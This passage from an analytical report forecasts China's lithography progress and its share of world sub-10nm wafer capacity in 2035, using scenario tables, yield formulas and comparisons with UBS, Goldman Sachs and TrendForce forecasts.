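### Reasons to expect it later

ASML's partners Zeiss and TRUMPF were world leaders before EUV began, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university and state research and have little experience of commercial production. China can't buy EUV parts from ASML's core suppliers because ASML contractually bars them from selling those parts to others. ASML also owns 24.9% of the Zeiss company that makes its mirrors, and bought its light-source maker, Cymer, in 2013. A single missing part would hold up a machine. TrendForce (2025) considers the need for a supply chain and decades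 of production data a bigger barrier than copying the equipment.

Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use Chinese scanners. One executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". The reluctance makes sense because ASML scanners, where fabs can get them, give higher yield and throughput. But this reluctance deprives Chinese toolmakers of the kind of help that ASML had from TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which also invested in the company.

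SMIC's recent tests suggest that this is changing, and the 50% rule and tighter export controls should change it further. SMIC may still be a less useful partner than TSMC was. Its engineers have less experience telling whether a fault comes from the scanner or another step, and its low yields leave fewer good wafers to learn from. Export controls on inspection and etching tools also make such tests harder.

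These obstacles matter most in the late stages of development, which took ASML the longest with EUV. Known designs and hired engineers can greatly shorten the early stages, but most of the development time would remain. The obstacles are less of a problem for immersion DUV, because Chinese fabs already know how to run a 7nm process on such machines.

### Did the July 2026 reports refute the forecast?

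About a month after the forecast, The Information reported that a Shanghai company had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project.

The reports concern an earlier milestone than the forecast, so they don't refute it. The mid-2030s date was for large-scale chip production at 7nm, and it was a midpoint, with 2032 as the earliest date. About five machines that still need testing are well short of large-scale production. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026), published two days after the news, also found no near-term threat to ASML.

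The forecast had even allowed for something similar. It cited a plan to mass-produce Yuliangsheng's scanner as early as 2027 and expected that machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which it dates to 2009. If the machines of 2026 are that good, China is a year ahead of the assumed schedule, and the sums become:

2026 + 6 years to the NXT:1980Di = 2032

2026 + 9 years to TSMC's 7nm = 2035

That is one year earlier than before in each case. The production plan is also modest evidence against the fear that no fab would accept a Chinese scanner.

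The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a reply. It had already said in its original post that the strongest evidence would be SMIC using many such machines in its own production, and had advised readers not to pay much attention to one-off announcements. Delivery of all 20 machines planned for 2027 would justify a larger revision, especially if some went to 7nm lines.

### The assessments of September 2026

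In September the bank UBS compared China's lithography with ASML's in 2004, about 15 years before mass production with EUV. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines between about 2028 and 2031, and considers Chinese EUV unlikely within a decade. Adding ASML's 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, which falls within the AI Futures Project's range but only partly confirms it, since both forecasts rely on ASML's history.

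UBS judges China's progress by its patents, particularly those for light sources and lasers, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Patents are harder to exaggerate than press releases, but the Shenzhen team works in secret and may not file any. Patents also reveal little about mirrors, which seem to be the prototype's main weakness. UBS expects Chinese DUV machines earlier than the AI Futures Project does, but it doesn't require them to make 7nm chips.

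Headlines have shortened the timeframes of several of this year's EUV forecasts by about six years. UBS's forecast covered the next ten years, to 2036, but TNW's headline changed this to "this decade", which ends in 2030. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) makes the same change to a forecast by Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, who thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but volume manufacturing is unlikely "within the next decade". TrendForce's March headline shortened a more optimistic forecast, predicting a "Chinese ASML" by 2030 although the professor it cites, Kwon Seok-joon, had said within a decade.

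A reasonable estimate for volume production of 7nm chips on Chinese DUV scanners is 2033, two years before the base rate's midpoint, with about a 65% chance by the end of 2035. The advantages of copying a known machine and SMIC's demand justify the earlier date. For volume production of 5nm chips with Chinese EUV, 2039 is a better central estimate, with about a 10% to 15% chance by the end of 2035. Most of that chance depends on AI or an alternative light source shortening the late stages of development, which took ASML a decade.

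## Working out China's share in 2035

China's share in 2035 can be forecast in the same way as the 2026 estimate of about 4%, by dividing China's capacity by the world total, but both figures have to be projected nine years ahead. The world total is easier to project.

### The world total

SEMI's forecast for capacity at 7nm and below ends at 1.4 million wafers a month in 2028. Extending it for seven more years gives:

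at 7% a year: 1.4 million × 1.07^7 ≈ 2.25 million

at 13% a year: 1.4 million × 1.13^7 ≈ 3.3 million

The lower rate would apply if, after 2028, advanced capacity grew only as fast as the industry average. The higher rate is slightly below the 14% a year that SEMI expected between 2024 and 2028.

Spending forecasts suggest that growth will be strong at first. Goldman Sachs expects global spending on wafer equipment to rise from $155 billion in 2026 to $281 billion in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *高盛：2028年晶圆制造设备支出或达2810亿美元，刻蚀和沉积设备有望领跑*. But SEMI expects spending on 300 mm fabs to fall by 6% in 2030, and each new node costs more per wafer. Yole Group puts the cost of a 2nm fab at more than $30 billion today and up to $50 billion within a decade. Some of the money also goes to upgrading existing lines. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reports that TSMC is converting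 5nm lines to 3nm, which adds nothing to the sub-10nm total. A reasonable middle estimate is growth of 10% a year, which gives about 2.7 million wafers in 2035.

### A projection that China has already passed

Few public projections of regional shares look this far ahead. The best known is by Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. It covers logic capacity below 10nm:

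| | 2022 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 69% | 47% |
| United States | 0% | 28% |
| Europe and Japan | 0% | About 12% |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% |
| Mainland China | 0% | 2% |

At the growth rates above, world capacity would be 1.8 to 2.3 million advanced wafers a month in 2032, and 2% of that is 37,000 to 46,000. The central estimate for China at the end of 2026 is already 45,000.

Varadarajan and colleagues expected China's share of 10nm to 22nm logic to rise from 6% to 19%, so they did not underrate China at every node. But they recorded no Chinese capacity below 10nm in 2022, when SMIC was already shipping 7nm-class chips, possibly because they excluded research fabs and any fab making fewer than 5,000 wafers a month.

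The projection is still a useful check on world growth. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. to triple overall chip production by 2032* points out that the projection seems to assume no expansion of Samsung's advanced capacity in South Korea. If South Korea's capacity stays constant while its share falls from 31% to 9%, the world total must grow 3.4-fold in ten years, or about 13% a year, which matches the higher of the two rates. If Samsung expands, everyone else's share will be smaller than the table shows.

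### Three illustrations

The scenarios below are illustrations, chosen to show what different levels of Chinese capacity would require. The simple share divides China's wafers by 2.25 million and by 3.3 million. This overstates China's share when its capacity is large, because its new wafers would also enlarge the world total. A better formula is:

share = C ÷ (C + R)

C is China's capacity and R is everyone else's. If 4% of the projected total is Chinese, R is between 2.16 and 3.16 million.

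| | Servicing ban | Steady expansion | Targets met late |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's capacity in 2035 (wpm) | 80,000 | 250,000 | 600,000 |
| Simple share | 2.4–3.6% | 8–11% | 18–27% |
| Corrected share | 2.5–3.6% | 7–10% | 16–22% |
| Wafers a month to add each year | 4,000 | 23,000 | 62,000 |
| Imported scanners on advanced lines | 35 | 70 | 100 |
| Chinese scanners on advanced lines | 0 | 70 | 160–300 |
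| Cost of new capacity | $11 billion | $62 billion | $167 billion |

The correction assumes that rivals build the same amount of capacity whatever China does. If Chinese wafers replaced orders that would have gone to TSMC, TSMC might build less, and the true share would lie between the two rows.

The costs use the central figure of $300 million per 1,000 wpm. Under the earlier central assumptions of 40 exposures per wafer, 150 wafers an hour and 85% uptime, one imported scanner supports about 2,300 wpm. A Chinese scanner is assumed to handle 100 wafers an hour with 70% uptime, which supports about 1,260 wpm.

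The servicing-ban scenario, in which China stays near 80,000 wafers per month, requires the MATCH Act to pass, the Commerce Department to refuse most service licences, and Congress to renew the controls when they lapse around the start of 2032. It also requires Chinese scanners to fail at 7nm, although they have about a 65% chance of reaching volume production there by the end of 2035. Money would not matter much, and yield could stay the same or get worse. China would still be short of the 100,000 wafers per month it reportedly wanted by early 2028.

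To reach 250,000 wpm through steady expansion, China would have to add slightly more each year than the 15,000 to 20,000 wpm that forecasters expected SMIC to add in 2026. Seventy imported scanners is less than a quarter of the roughly 300 immersion machines already in the country, but memory makers want them too. The memory maker CXMT could expand from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). Assuming ten immersion exposures per extra wafer, that expansion alone would occupy 33 scanners.

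Steady expansion also needs a supply of the other tools. Goldman expects Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market to rise from 26% in 2025 to 38% by 2028 (Kim, 2026, *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028*), but most of the equipment would still be foreign. The money is easier to find, since $62 billion over nine years is about $7 billion a year and Goldman expects Chinese chipmakers of all kinds to invest $82 billion in 2030 alone. Yields would also have to improve enough for designers without state support to buy the wafers.

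In the **targets met late** scenario, China reaches the leaked goal that Nikkei Asia reported for 2030 five years late. China could afford the cost of about $19 billion a year. There might also be enough customers, since Goldman expects Chinese demand to roughly match the goal by 2035.

The main difficulty is getting enough machines. China would need about 160 domestic scanners as productive as ASML's, or nearly 300 at the lower speed, all good enough for advanced lines. Each year it would also have to add more 7nm-class and 5nm-class wafer capacity than SMIC now adds at all nodes combined. Yields would need to approach TSMC's, because it would be hard to find buyers for that many chips from a low-yield process.

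### Where Goldman's forecast fits

Goldman's forecast of 410,000 wafers a month in 2035 falls between steady expansion and the late targets, but it can mean two different things. In the bank's model, SMIC adds 30,000 to 50,000 wpm a year until 2031 and, Kim reports, 20,000 a year after that. Starting from the central estimate for 2025, that gives:

low: 30,000 + 6 × 30,000 + 4 × 20,000 = 290,000

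high: 30,000 + 6 × 50,000 + 4 × 20,000 = 410,000

The high result matches Goldman's figure exactly, which suggests that 410,000 is capacity before adjusting for yield. But the model's starting point of about 10,000 wafers in 2025 is far too low for unadjusted capacity. That number makes more sense if Goldman multiplies wafer capacity by the share of chips that work. The bank puts SMIC's yield at 23% in 2026, and 23% of 43,000 wafers is about 10,000.

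If Goldman makes the same deduction in 2035, when it expects a yield of 75%, 410,000 good wafers would require about 547,000 wpm of capacity. Companies other than SMIC would have to supply at least 137,000 wpm of that. China's corrected share would be 11% to 16% if the 410,000 figure is plain capacity and 15% to 20% if it already allows for yield.

Both versions depend on lithography. Under the central assumptions, 410,000 wafers per month would take about 180 scanners as productive as ASML's, equal to more than half of China's present fleet. Goldman expects chipmakers to keep relying on ASML, so a strict MATCH Act would undercut its forecast.

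### Working chips instead of wafers

To estimate China's share of working chips, each side's wafers have to be multiplied by its yield:

share of working chips = C × Yc ÷ (C × Yc + R × Yr)

Yc is China's yield and Yr is everyone else's. The formula assumes that both make dies of the same size. Kim gives TSMC's yield as above 90%, so Yr is set at 90%. Yc is 50% under a servicing ban and 75%, Goldman's figure, in the other two scenarios. The last column also assumes that chips made outside China have twice the transistor density, which is roughly the advantage of TSMC's N3P over SMIC's N+3.

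| | Wafers | Working chips | Working transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing ban | 2.5–3.6% | 1.4–2.0% | 0.7–1.0% |
| Steady expansion | 7–10% | 6–9% | 3–5% |
| Targets met late | 16–22% | 14–19% | 7–10% |

Goldman's yields are hard to compare. On a 665 mm² die, like those in the Ascend 910C, a yield of 23% implies 0.22 defects per cm², close to the 0.2 assumed for SMIC today. Raising that yield to 75% would require a fivefold improvement, to 0.04 defects per cm². TSMC's 90% would require less than 0.02, so that figure probably describes smaller dies. If TSMC's yield on large dies is well below 90%, China's share of working AI chips would be somewhat higher than the table shows.

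The density assumption may overstate China's share. By 2035 much of the world's capacity will be at 2nm or beyond, while SMIC's most plausible next node without EUV, the hypothetical N+4, would be only about a fifth denser than N+3.

### Almost none of the leading edge

China could have a tenth of the world's sub-10nm wafers in 2035 and still make almost nothing at 3nm and below. Its rivals are already expanding quickly at those nodes. Reports of TSMC's 2nm capacity at the end of 2026 range from 90,000 wpm (정, 2026, *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*) to 120,000 wpm (董, *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*). All rely on unnamed suppliers or industry sources, but they agree that TSMC will also have about 180,000 wpm at 3nm. TSMC's 2nm lines alone can therefore start at least twice as many wafers as all of China's 7nm-class lines.

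TSMC has said that its 2nm capacity will grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Two years at that rate would take it to between 260,000 and 350,000 wafers per month. SEMI forecasts more than 500,000 wafers per month at 2nm and below in 2028, so the rest would come from companies such as Samsung and Intel.

Adding TSMC's expected 210,000 wpm at 3nm in mid-2027 to SEMI's 500,000 gives a rough world total of 710,000 wpm at 3nm and below in 2028. If all the growth in advanced capacity after 2028 is at these nodes, the total in 2035 will be between 1.6 and 2.6 million wpm.

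China's share of that total is probably zero or close to it. Volume production with Chinese EUV has only a 10% to 15% chance of starting by the end of 2035, and it would target 5nm first. Even if China had capacity for 20,000 wafers per month at 3nm by then, its share would be about 1%.

If capacity is counted by node name, China's share of the leading edge depends partly on what SMIC calls its processes. SMIC's hypothetical N+5 process would be more than a quarter less dense than TSMC's N3P, but if SMIC sold it as "3nm", the count would show a large Chinese share.

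### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time. The starting point here is steady expansion with 10% world growth, which puts China's share at 8.7% of wafers.

| Input | Worse for China | Better for China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scanners on advanced lines (70) | None: 5.8% | 200: 13.6% |
| Exposures per wafer (40) | 60: 6.0% | 30: 11.2% |
| Imported scanners in service (70) | 35: 6.0% | 100: 10.8% |
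| Growth outside China (10% a year) | 13%: 7.3% | 7%: 10.3% |
| Chinese EUV (none by 2035) | No change: 8.7% | Production from 2033 adds 40,000 wpm: 9.9% |
| Yield (75%), as a share of working chips (7.3%) | 50%: 5.0% | 90%: 8.7% |

The supply of Chinese immersion scanners matters most, partly because it is so uncertain. Nobody has shown that these machines can make 7nm-class chips, but if China is building 100 a year by 2030, as Dylan Patel guesses, it would easily have 200 for advanced lines by 2035. Their speed also matters, since 70 Chinese scanners as productive as ASML's would raise China's share to 10.9%.

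Losing servicing has a smaller effect by itself because Chinese scanners can make up for some of the loss. If servicing stopped and no Chinese scanner qualified, the share would fall to 3.0%. A forecast should treat these two events as linked, because a servicing ban would make Chinese fabs more willing to use domestic scanners but could also cut off the foreign parts those scanners contain.

The number of exposures per wafer depends partly on which chips SMIC chooses to make. If SMIC moved lines to 5nm-class chips, each wafer would need more exposures, so China's share of wafers would fall even as its technology improved.

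The date when Chinese EUV becomes available has little effect on China's wafer share in 2035, because even an early start would leave only a year or two to build up production. The date would matter much more in a forecast for 2045, or in one that counted only the leading edge.

A reasonable forecast is that China will have about 9% of the world's sub-10nm wafer capacity at the end of 2035, with an 80% chance that the share is between 3% and 18%. This range is a judgement, since the odds of a servicing ban can't be calculated. The central estimate is close to what steady expansion would produce, because steady expansion requires the smallest change from the present pace. There are reasons to adjust it upward, given Goldman's forecast, or downward, given the MATCH Act.

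### Mistakes that distort the share

A common mistake is to project China's growth but not its rivals'. Dividing China's projected 250,000 wafers by the 2026 world total of 1.16 million gives 22%, about two and a half times its share when growth elsewhere is included. The same mistake can overstate the shares of China's rivals, for example when a projection of America's share leaves out Samsung's expansion.

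Targets are also easy to mistake for capacity. A forecaster who took the leaked goal of 600,000 wafers in 2030 at face value would give China more than a third of the world total that year. Even purchased machines don't count as capacity until the fab has the supporting tools to run them as a line.

The headline of 快科技's *10年逆袭增长8倍！中国大陆先进制程自给率将达66%* (2026) presents a forecast as a fact, stating that China's self-sufficiency in advanced chips "will reach" 66%. That figure is Goldman's projection of 410,000 wafers divided by Chinese demand of 619,000, so it is a share of China's own market. The same 410,000 wafers would be less than a fifth of world capacity.

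The largest errors in forecasts of leading-edge capacity come from treating prototypes as production machines. The Shenzhen EUV prototype has a 2028 target for working chips, but ASML needed about another decade after that stage to reach production. Treating 2028 as the start of production would give China several years of EUV output by 2035. The same error can occur on a smaller scale with immersion scanners, because Aishengna's machines add no 7nm capacity until a fab qualifies them for that work.
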